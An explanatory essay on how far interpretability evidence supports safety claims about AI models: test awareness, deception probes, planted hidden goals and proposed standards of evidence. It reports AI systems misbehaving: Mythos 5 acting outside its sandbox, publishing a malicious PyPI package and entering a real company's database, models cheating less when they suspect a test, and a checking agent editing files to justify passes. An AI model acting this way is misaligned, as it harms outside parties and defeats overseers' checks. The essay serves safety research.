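Gao cites as evidence of progress OpenAI's models whose weights are mostly zero, in which about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain a simple behaviour. By comparison, the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names have 1,664 channels. But OpenAI trained the new models to be easy to read, and its *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet". Gao also says that all existing methods score zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise.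 One commenter thinks the goal is unattainable, because fully answering any question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it.

Google DeepMind's team once shared the ambitious goal but now prefers *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. Examples include finding a model's hidden goal and predicting which small prompt change will stop a behaviour. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that simple methods had sometimes beaten complex ones on such tasks. The team acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that openly write that they should lie.

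*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that judging interpretability by whether it beats methods that ignore the network's internals will favor work that performs well over work that explains the network. The history of batch normalization shows that this risk is real. The proxy tasks that require using an explanation to make a prediction are less vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that networks contain neat mechanisms. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. They argue that if a short explanation could capture a model that takes up terabytes, the model wouldn't need to be so large. Shorter explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in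 which researchers spent months finding a circuit that did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in saying that no interpretability finding has stood the test of time, given the evidence for the findings on modular addition and induction heads. But both findings are narrow, so they don't answer the objection about model size. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and adjust patterns across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty. This avoids tracing every mechanism, but researchers still have to show that the direction represents honesty and not something that usually accompanies it.

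Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify the assumption behind this dispute, which is that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without it.

Participants in the dialogue also disagreed about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. One estimated that losing just 2% of GPT-4's improvement over very simple word statistics would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5, so an explanation that covered 90% could miss everything that makes the stronger model dangerous. Another replied that the important differences may lie in a few places that researchers can study directly, and that some of the apparent shortfall comes from the disturbance that ablation causes. At the time, one of the best explanations of a single attention head covered 77% of its effect, or 30 to 40% in a more specific version. That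 much coverage may be enough to predict a particular mistake, but not to rule out a hidden plan.

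## What do current safety claims about model internals rest on?

AI companies already use partial explanations of their models when they judge whether a new model is safe. Anthropic publishes a *system card* with each new Claude model, and several of these cards contain claims about the model's internals, for example that it detects when it is being tested or breaking rules. Other claims, about "personas", lies and hidden goals, come from research papers.

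A measurement inside a model can help predict, change or explain the model's behaviour. Being able to predict or change behaviour doesn't mean we can explain it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a sedative can stop a person from lying without showing why they lied.

### Does the model recognise a test?

A model that behaved well only in tests would pass them all, but the results wouldn't show how it behaves elsewhere. Developers therefore look for signs of *test awareness*, some of which are easy to find because the model writes that it suspects a test. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld its full results on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it was also aware of being tested at times when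 it didn't write this. Checking that expectation requires evidence from inside the model.

The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published a few weeks earlier, included such evidence. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with test awareness, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This suggests that the representations affect behaviour, although suppressing them can also disturb the model in unrelated ways.

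Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features mattered, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. Such estimates need checking, since McCann found that they can correlate poorly with the measured effects of a patch. Failure-First reports that in about 29% of the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

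Newer cards rely on the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, which turns a single activation vector into a written description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, gives an example from an early version. Over many simulated months, a user became heavily dependent on the model, which kept directing the user back to friends and a therapist. Nobody mentioned grading, but the NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example".

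The conversation was artificial, and an NLA that only detected its artificial style could have produced the same description. It doesn't show that the model used this information or would have behaved worse without it.

The card's other example has a similar weakness. While rewriting a browser game, the model claimed to have run a simulation, although it had no way to run code. According to the NLA's description, the model "never actually ran it in the session". This may show that the model knew it was making the result up. But a careful reader could infer the same thing from the conversation, and the activations contain a lot of information about the conversation. One possible control is to show the model the same passage and attribute it to someone else. If the NLA still describes a fabrication, it may be describing the text rather than the model's knowledge of its own conduct.

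For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scored test awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then gave it a score. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As reported by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts reached this level, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure, so the figures don't form one trend.)

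The scale makes a causal claim, because a high score means that the awareness shaped a choice. But a judge's opinion that a readout and a choice are connected is not experimental evidence that one affected the other. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. If 43% of good results depended on the model recognising the test, the results would be much less reassuring than if the model would have made the same choices anyway.

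In other cases the reported effects are small. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness has only modestly affected behaviour. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a similar finding for Claude Fable 5. In coding environments where models are especially likely to try to trick the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden signs that the model was aware of being graded. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but not the code itself.

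Researchers can also measure how test awareness affects behaviour without looking inside the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, the result is more direct evidence that test awareness changes behaviour than a score for how aware the model seems.

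### What Mythos 5 believed

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time.

Mythos Preview had features labelled "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Failure-First reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active when the model did these things, even when its written reasoning showed no clear sign of it. But these features may respond to the subject matter. A break-in could activate them whether the model commits it, reads about it or carries it out with the owner's permission. Comparing the same commands in authorised and unauthorised tasks would help separate these possibilities.

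A later claim about Mythos 5's beliefs was tested much better. Anthropic had given several Claude models hacking exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

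The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, so in July Anthropic said the model had attacked its targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

According to the July explanation, the false instruction led to the attack by making the model believe the targets were simulated. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from earlier points in the transcript with changed evidence. When it strengthened the signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant for the exercise) in about 45% of runs, with or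 without the change.

A large change in the stated belief therefore left the behaviour almost unchanged, much as batch normalization kept working when researchers made the layer inputs unstable. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, though it doesn't show that belief was irrelevant. When Anthropic added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so instead. The weaker signs may have failed to stop the model because a possibility of real harm was not enough, or because they changed its written reasoning more than they changed whatever controlled its actions.

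Anthropic now attributes the incident to recklessness and *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model's recent activity also seemed to keep it going. A reminder to stay within the task stopped 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

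All of these experiments changed the model's input and observed its output. For internal evidence, Anthropic used the NLA and a second tool, the *template lens*, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The NLA's output can be made up, and the lens gives only single-word scores, so Anthropic treats agreement between the two as meaningful. That agreement would mean less if both tools were responding to the same words in the transcript. Anthropic concluded only that the internal evidence "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state.

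Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But in this incident, both were in doubt. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time ordinarily, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. A new automatic monitor that checks written reasoning would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

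In a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the incident for AISI using simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems. The team recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

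XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models did better because of better training or test awareness. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the exercise was simulated. A simulation can't show what they would do if they thought the targets were real. A well-tested internal measure of test awareness could show whether the newer models still restrain themselves when they don't suspect a test.

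### Scrambled labels

Suppose researchers find a direction they label "test awareness", change a model's activations along it, and see the model behave differently. The effect may come from test awareness itself or just from pushing the activations in an unusual way. A random direction is a common control, but *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that it can be too easy to beat.

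The study gave small language models multiple-choice questions that included a misleading statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, the statement raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, these models gave the expert as a reason in at most 1.8% of cases. The study examined whether the computation that produced the explanation still used the misleading statement, even when the explanation didn't mention it.

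In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction from which a simple formula could recover the cue almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.95. Changing the activations along it had the largest effect in the study and clearly beat a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by exactly the same procedure, but with the cue labels scrambled. This direction should know nothing about which answer the expert had chosen, yet it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The evidence for the cue is only what remains:

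specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled one

If the real direction moves a score by 10 points and the scrambled one moves it by 7, only 3 points can count as evidence that the cue itself matters. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established", though the model may still use it by another route. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the two interventions had changed its activations by different amounts.

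These were small models and a simple cue, so the percentages don't carry over to Claude. But the same control would be useful for checking any claim that a direction for test awareness or wrongdoing affects behaviour. For test awareness, researchers could shuffle the labels on the test and non-test transcripts, refit the direction, and see how much of the effect remains.

### A toxic persona

When developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, the model can start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. Several features that became more active resembled character types, and the most influential was a "toxic persona" feature.

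This feature helped predict which fine-tuned models were misaligned. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made such answers less common.

The explanatory claim is that bad training data cause misalignment by activating a toxic persona. Weakening the feature after training tests this directly. If most of the misalignment disappears, the feature is probably important. But a feature for a general tendency to write harmful text could give the same result, and "persona" implies a coherent character that the model adopts. The team also chose the feature partly by testing which of many candidates changed behaviour. Eftekharizadeh's rules forbid choosing a site by the outcome of the intervention, because such a search favours any site that produces the effect, regardless of why.

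Later work supports the claim that misaligned models share a mechanism more than the claim that this mechanism represents a character. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a smaller open model without using a sparse autoencoder. It found that a direction taken from one misaligned version of the model could be used to reduce misalignment in versions trained on different bad data. This would be unexpected if the direction only happened to fit one training run. The direction may still represent harmful content in general rather than a character.

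### Probes for lies

Claims about deception probes are more modest. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in simple cases where they told the model to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probes scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one between 96% and 99.9% of the time.

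This is good evidence that the probes transfer, at least to these settings. The best probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. But such an alarm is less useful when deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers consider the probes' performance insufficient for a robust defence.

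A probe can be useful without explaining anything. It may respond to an intention to deceive, or to something that usually accompanies deception, such as text about secrets. The difference matters when one occurs without the other, as may have happened in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. If the model's reasoning had led it to accept a false conclusion, a probe trained on deliberate lies might have stayed below its threshold while the model attacked real systems.

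### Planted goals

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the *reward model*, the network that scores answers during training, and to hide this goal. Three of four other teams found the goal without being told what it was.

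The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. A fairer comparison would give some teams the training data without the weights and others the weights without the data. The goal may also have been easier to find than one that arose naturally, because the training data described the errors in detail.

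Newer methods may make such audits more successful without making them more explanatory. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced *introspection adapters*, which train a language model to report behaviours that it learned in fine-tuning. If a model reliably reports a planted goal, the audit has succeeded, but auditors still don't know which internal computation implements the goal. They also need to check whether the method works for behaviours that nobody planted. As with probes, the method would need a good record on unfamiliar cases before auditors could justify relying on it, however appealing the account of its mechanism.

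### The weight of internal evidence at release

Anthropic's release decisions in 2026 seem to depend much more on capabilities and observed behaviour than on internal evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, begins its argument about misalignment by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose a very low risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning properties. This argument depends on the judgement of Fable 5 being correct.

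In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, so the change was based on what models had done, not on a new finding about their activations. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as in those incidents.

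The same card does include an analysis of internals, in which an investigator based on Claude used the NLA to look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. Some readouts suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Others suggested that it treated an action as approved when the user had never approved it. Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment concerns and that they were consistent with earlier models.

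The analysis offers limited reassurance, partly because the activations came from an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so it could reveal little about problems that did not show in the model's behaviour, where internal evidence is most needed. Similarity to earlier models is also weak reassurance, since Mythos 5 was one of them.

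The "low" rating has not changed since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites the company's August Risk Report for the rating. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the same rating for Mythos 5.2, but described such marginal judgements as "a function of vibes". On this view, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression, usually well. It is hard to say how much internal measurements contribute to such decisions.

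Outsiders have had limited means of checking these claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the report, so they could not repeat its analyses. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. The company agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents.

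## What evidence should a claim about a safety-relevant circuit meet?

METR had only Anthropic's written report, and readers of interpretability papers often have only the paper. In 2026 several groups proposed standards that would make claims about a model's internals easier to check. Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. They say researchers have largely assumed that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, without testing whether it does.

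### Stating the claim and its assumptions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the question they answer, using refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer's activations shows only that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, researchers can conclude that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A third kind of claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have stopped one particular jailbreak. Even a correct answer may not apply to any other prompt.

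They compare the identifiability problem to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but testing them with a magnet reveals that only one is magnetised.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state what has to be true for the evidence to single out one cause. They propose five rules:

1. The abstract says whether the claim is causal.
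2. It names the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. The main text lists the assumptions.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. They explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

A claim about a safety-relevant circuit should state the assumptions it depends on, as economists already do for similar claims. For GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, these would include that the circuit contains every path that produces the behaviour, and that patching does not activate a path the model doesn't normally use. The backup heads and misleading patches in GPT-2 showed that both assumptions can fail.

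Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. By the audit's criteria, none included a test that could have refuted its claim. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the two, and three partly did so. One person coded the papers, which were chosen for the purpose, and some verdicts seem harsh. For example, Lin and Liu give the paper on the GPT-2 circuit a "no" for tests that could refute its claim, although its researchers reported that the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness.

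A follow-up on 30 papers also found no sections on assumptions. But its two coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not know whether the main texts had such sections.

### Controls and thresholds

Researchers should disclose what could be wrong with a claim, but they still have to check it. Eftekharizadeh, whose scrambled labels reproduced most of an apparent effect, proposes a different control for each kind of evidence. If a few components seem to carry an effect, researchers should compare them with the same number of components of the same type in the same layers. If the evidence comes from patching, they should also patch in activity from a run where the variable had a different value. In one such test, the original activity moved the model's output by 0.194 on the scale used, and activity from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all the effect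 came from patching itself, regardless of the cue.

The rule for passing uses the share of the effect that the control reproduces:

control share = |effect of the control| / |effect of the real intervention|

The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the control's share of the effect has to be below 0.5. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, but a control that contains no information about the variable shouldn't produce half the effect. A claim has to pass this test, but passing isn't enough to establish it, and failing means only that the claim is "not established". Researchers also have to compare how much each intervention changed the activations. The size of the change differed about threefold between interventions in the one result that passed.

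*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers need matched interventions before they say what role an attention head plays in a behaviour. This applies even when the head matters for the behaviour, contains readable information about it, and has an effect that researchers can remove and restore.

Even a good control is less convincing if researchers choose the pass mark after seeing the result. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) avoids this by archiving its pass marks, and the wording of its conclusion for each outcome, before the data exist. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and it reports them as failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publishes a list of its predictions, including two that met the conditions for refutation it had set in advance. Its researchers also trained three sets of networks that they have left unexamined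 for testing later predictions. When plans change, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) records each change with a date before recalculating anything, so readers can separate predictions from discoveries.

Fixing a threshold doesn't help if the explanation is almost certain to pass. McCann set four numerical limits for an explanation of a small bracket-tracking transformer. The explanation failed one because the network's outputs differed from the intended algorithm's by 1.74 times the allowed amount. It passed the other three, but passing was almost automatic because McCann had built the reference description from the network's own weights. When McCann applied the same three tests across separately trained networks, all three failed.

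### Rerunning the work

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns a study's code and checks its conclusions. They tried it on 30 interpretability studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the 30 failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the conclusions match the results.

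The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because a study failed a check if any of three runs flagged a problem, and the checks covered redundant code as well as wrong results. The agent and the human evaluators agreed about redundancy in only 30 to 40% of cases.

More worryingly, all 20 agent-written studies failed the check on statistical uncertainty, compared with 40% of the human-written ones. One agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit alone achieved −4.2% of the model's performance. In another study, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. A reader could catch the first error by comparing the report with the recorded results, and the second by checking the random control that the study had already run.

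The checking agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human evaluators found, plus 51 they had missed. It also needs monitoring, because in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass.

### Shared guidelines and a general rating

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. Its main example of why this is needed is the dispute about how networks combine shuffles. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn readers if one turns out to be false. Useful advice would gradually become shared guidelines, just as biologists agreed on the minimum information to report about gene-activity experiments. The proposal depends on volunteers, and the team had not yet recruited any.

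*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts chose, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, then bases its answer on them.

| Method | Can be proved wrong | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
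| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. These ratings are the team's judgements, not experimental results, and a rating for a whole method is weak evidence about a particular claim. For example, attention maps get the worst rating, but the account of induction heads correctly predicted where heads would attend in random text.

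The team's best argument for prediction uses an invented example. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation masculine might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. The two explanations predict the same activity on sentences like those in the training data but different activity on a sentence about a female doctor, so testing such a sentence can settle the question.

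### Four grades of use

These standards mostly apply to any paper, but how much evidence a claim needs also depends on how people will use it. A claim used to justify releasing a model needs more evidence than one used to guide research, because an error could harm many people rather than waste some time. The table combines the proposals with the tests that exposed bad explanations of training tricks.

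| Use | Required tests | Results that withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead: decide what to study next | State the claim and how many candidates the search covered; compare with random components or an untrained network; share code that runs | The effect is no larger than the control's, or a rerun doesn't reproduce it |
| Monitoring signal: choose outputs for review | Fix the alarm threshold, then count misses and false alarms on new cases, including ones where the behaviour occurs without its usual signs; compare with a monitor that reads only the text | Misses or false alarms exceed the limit, or the text monitor does as well |
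| Reason to change a model: remove or weaken a circuit | Remove only the named variable; use two ablation methods and new prompts; look for backup mechanisms and damage to other abilities | A control may produce half the effect; only one ablation method works; or the behaviour returns by another route |
| Reason to deploy a model | Repeat the tests for changing a model on the exact version for release; have independent analysts reach the same conclusion; make blind predictions; find similar behaviour that others have planted | A key prediction fails, auditors miss a planted behaviour, or an incident contradicts the claim; any change to the model suspends the claim until a retest |

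Not every claim has to meet every grade of evidence. A monitoring signal, for example, doesn't need an explanation, but it has to add something to simpler methods, and Barez and colleagues say it is still an open question whether interpretability does so for safety tasks. If a text monitor detects just as much, the internal signal might still be worth keeping as a backup.

Deployment is the hardest case because it often depends on a claim that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent. A failed search is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the goal. Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 planted goals. If real goals were equally easy to find, auditors would miss 10% of them. A clean result would then lower a 10% prior probability of a hidden goal to about 1%, assuming no false alarms. But real goals may be harder to find. If auditors would find only half of them,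 the probability would fall only to about 5%.

For this reason, a circuit claim should not be the only reason to deploy a model, even if the claim earns the highest grade. Barez and colleagues also recommend using interpretability as one safeguard among several. Mahale's rule that most defensible analyses must agree could serve as the test for independent analysts, as long as the statement they agree on is specific enough to be proved wrong.

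### A hypothetical concealment circuit

In a hypothetical example, a model hides its mistakes from users on 40% of 500 test prompts, and researchers find a group of attention heads that they call the "concealment" circuit. Zeroing these heads' activity lowers the concealment rate to 12%, a drop of 28 percentage points. But zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowers it to 15%, a drop of 25 points. Only 3 of the 28 points are specific to the circuit, and the control share, the fraction of the drop that random heads reproduce, is 25/28, or 89%.

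Zeroing so many heads may just prevent the model from writing a convincing cover story. The researchers could check this by sorting the answers into admissions, concealments and nonsense. Suppose the untouched model admits the mistake in 60% of cases, and the model without the circuit admits it in 62%, hides it in 12% and writes nonsense in the other 26%. The ablation has then made the model much less competent while increasing admissions by only two percentage points.

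At this point the circuit is at most a weak research lead. With 500 prompts per condition, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −1 to 7 points. The researchers shouldn't conclude that the circuit has no role, though, because the ablation did too much damage to test that.

The next test is gentler and copies in the heads' activity from runs in which the model admitted a mistake. One control does the same to random heads, and the other copies activity into the circuit from different runs in which the model hid a mistake. The table uses whichever control had the larger effect. The last column is the upper end of a rough 95% interval, which treats the conditions as independent samples. The later tests use 2,000 prompts each.

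| Test | Concealment, untouched model | Circuit changed | Control | Control share | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, original prompts | 40% | 12% | 15% | 89% | 104% |
| Activity from honest runs, original prompts | 40% | 22% | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| Activity from honest runs, new prompts | 38% | 23% | 35% | 20% | 38% |
| Mean ablation, new prompts | 38% | 24% | 34% | 29% | 47% |
| Activity from honest runs, prompts about broken rules | 30% | 28% | 28% | Too little effect to judge | – |
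| Activity from honest runs, second training run | 38% | 31% | 35% | 43% | 80% |

The second row looks much better, but the upper end is still above 50%, and the researchers chose this method after the first one failed. So they commit to two methods and a 50% limit before seeing results on new prompts, and both methods pass.

Another test uses prompts on which the model can hide that it broke a rule, rather than that it made a mistake. The circuit has no clear effect on these prompts. It seems to help the model hide mistakes, so "concealment" was too broad a label.

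For the next test, the researchers retrain the model from different random starting weights. The same heads may not do the same job in the new model, so they repeat the entire search instead of reusing the old list. The new circuit has a smaller effect, and most of that effect might also appear in the control. This doesn't refute the finding about the first model, but the researchers can't assume it applies to the next one.

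Finally, another team receives the description of the first model's circuit, along with the circuit's activity on 200 new prompts where the model hides a mistake. For each prompt, the team predicts whether copying in activity from honest runs will make the model admit the mistake. The team is right 158 times, compared with 134 for a classifier that reads only the text and 122 for always guessing no. The circuit therefore helps predict what the intervention will do on new prompts.

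The original claim was that the model has a concealment circuit. The surviving claim is only that these heads contribute to hiding mistakes in the first model. That could justify changing the model if the researchers find no serious damage to its other abilities and no backup mechanism that restores the behaviour. They would also have to show that changing the circuit works better than ordinary retraining, since the model still hides 23% of its mistakes. The claim does not justify deploying the model. To use the circuit's activity as an alarm, the researchers would need to measure its misses and false alarms, which none of these tests did.

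### Too early, too expensive or too slow

Some researchers think it is too early for standards because the methods are still changing. They have a point, since a test that looks sensible today may turn out to be faulty, as did the check for misleading patches that rejected the right neuron in a toy network. Lin and Liu reply that they ask only for assumptions the experiments already need, and Lan and colleagues would keep their guidelines minimal and open to revision. It also helps if a standard specifies the question to answer but not the tool to use. For example, it will still be worth asking whether a random direction could produce the same effect even if nobody uses sparse autoencoders in five years.

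The effort needed to meet a standard depends on the grade. In Bai and colleagues' study, people took 2.2 hours on average to check a study, and 3.35 hours for human-written ones. The agent usually took less than half an hour for agent-written studies and about an hour for the others. Checking a study is therefore little work compared with producing a paper. Training a leading language model a second time would take vastly more resources, so it makes sense to require this only for claims about how such models generally work. For a decision about one model, tests on that model matter more.

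Standards could also discourage exploration, especially if reviewers treat an unexpected finding as a broken promise. This is partly why the lowest grade requires so little. Researchers can search freely if they report how much they searched and test the result on new data. In Eftekharizadeh's study, one small effect would have looked like a discovery without the second test, because it was clearly above zero on the data used to choose the design but disappeared on the final test data.

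A more serious risk is that the tests become a formality. Lin and Liu accept that authors might paste in standard lists of assumptions, and want reviewers to distinguish these from real ones. Bai and colleagues say that passing their checks doesn't guarantee good research. A developer that needs a particular answer by a release date has even more reason to choose easy tests, so someone else should choose the planted behaviours and prediction cases for the deployment grade.

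Lan and colleagues also discuss the view that if changing a direction makes a model behave better, there is no need to ask whether the explanation is right. They answer that someone still has to define "better" and check it in conditions like those of real use. Good results on realistic cases may be enough for a monitor, but not for a claim about situations that nobody can test.

Urgent decisions are harder because developers and governments sometimes have to act before good evidence exists. The alternatives to interpretability also have limits. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who work for the company Lexsi Labs, point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden goal. They want outside evaluators to have enough access to run probes and patching experiments and to compare models before and after training. But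 they agree that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to fill the gap alone.

Weak evidence can be enough to justify a cautious step. Suppose an internal warning has a 30% chance of being right, and extra human review uses 1 unit of resources but prevents a loss of 20 units if the warning is right. The review's expected benefit is 6 units, so it is worthwhile. If a reassuring claim about a circuit has a 70% chance of being right, dropping the review because of it would save 1 unit but add an expected loss of 6, from a 30% chance of losing 20. The claim therefore doesn't justify dropping the review, even though it is more likely to be right than the warning. When time is short, developers can act on poorly tested evidence of danger, but they should be much slower to remove a safeguard when the evidence of safety is poorly tested.

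### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act does require explanations, but not circuits. Its main duties in this area apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on use and includes credit scoring. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) divides these duties into three layers:

- Providers must prepare technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).
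- They must give users instructions that cover the system's limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people can oversee it (Articles 13 and 14).
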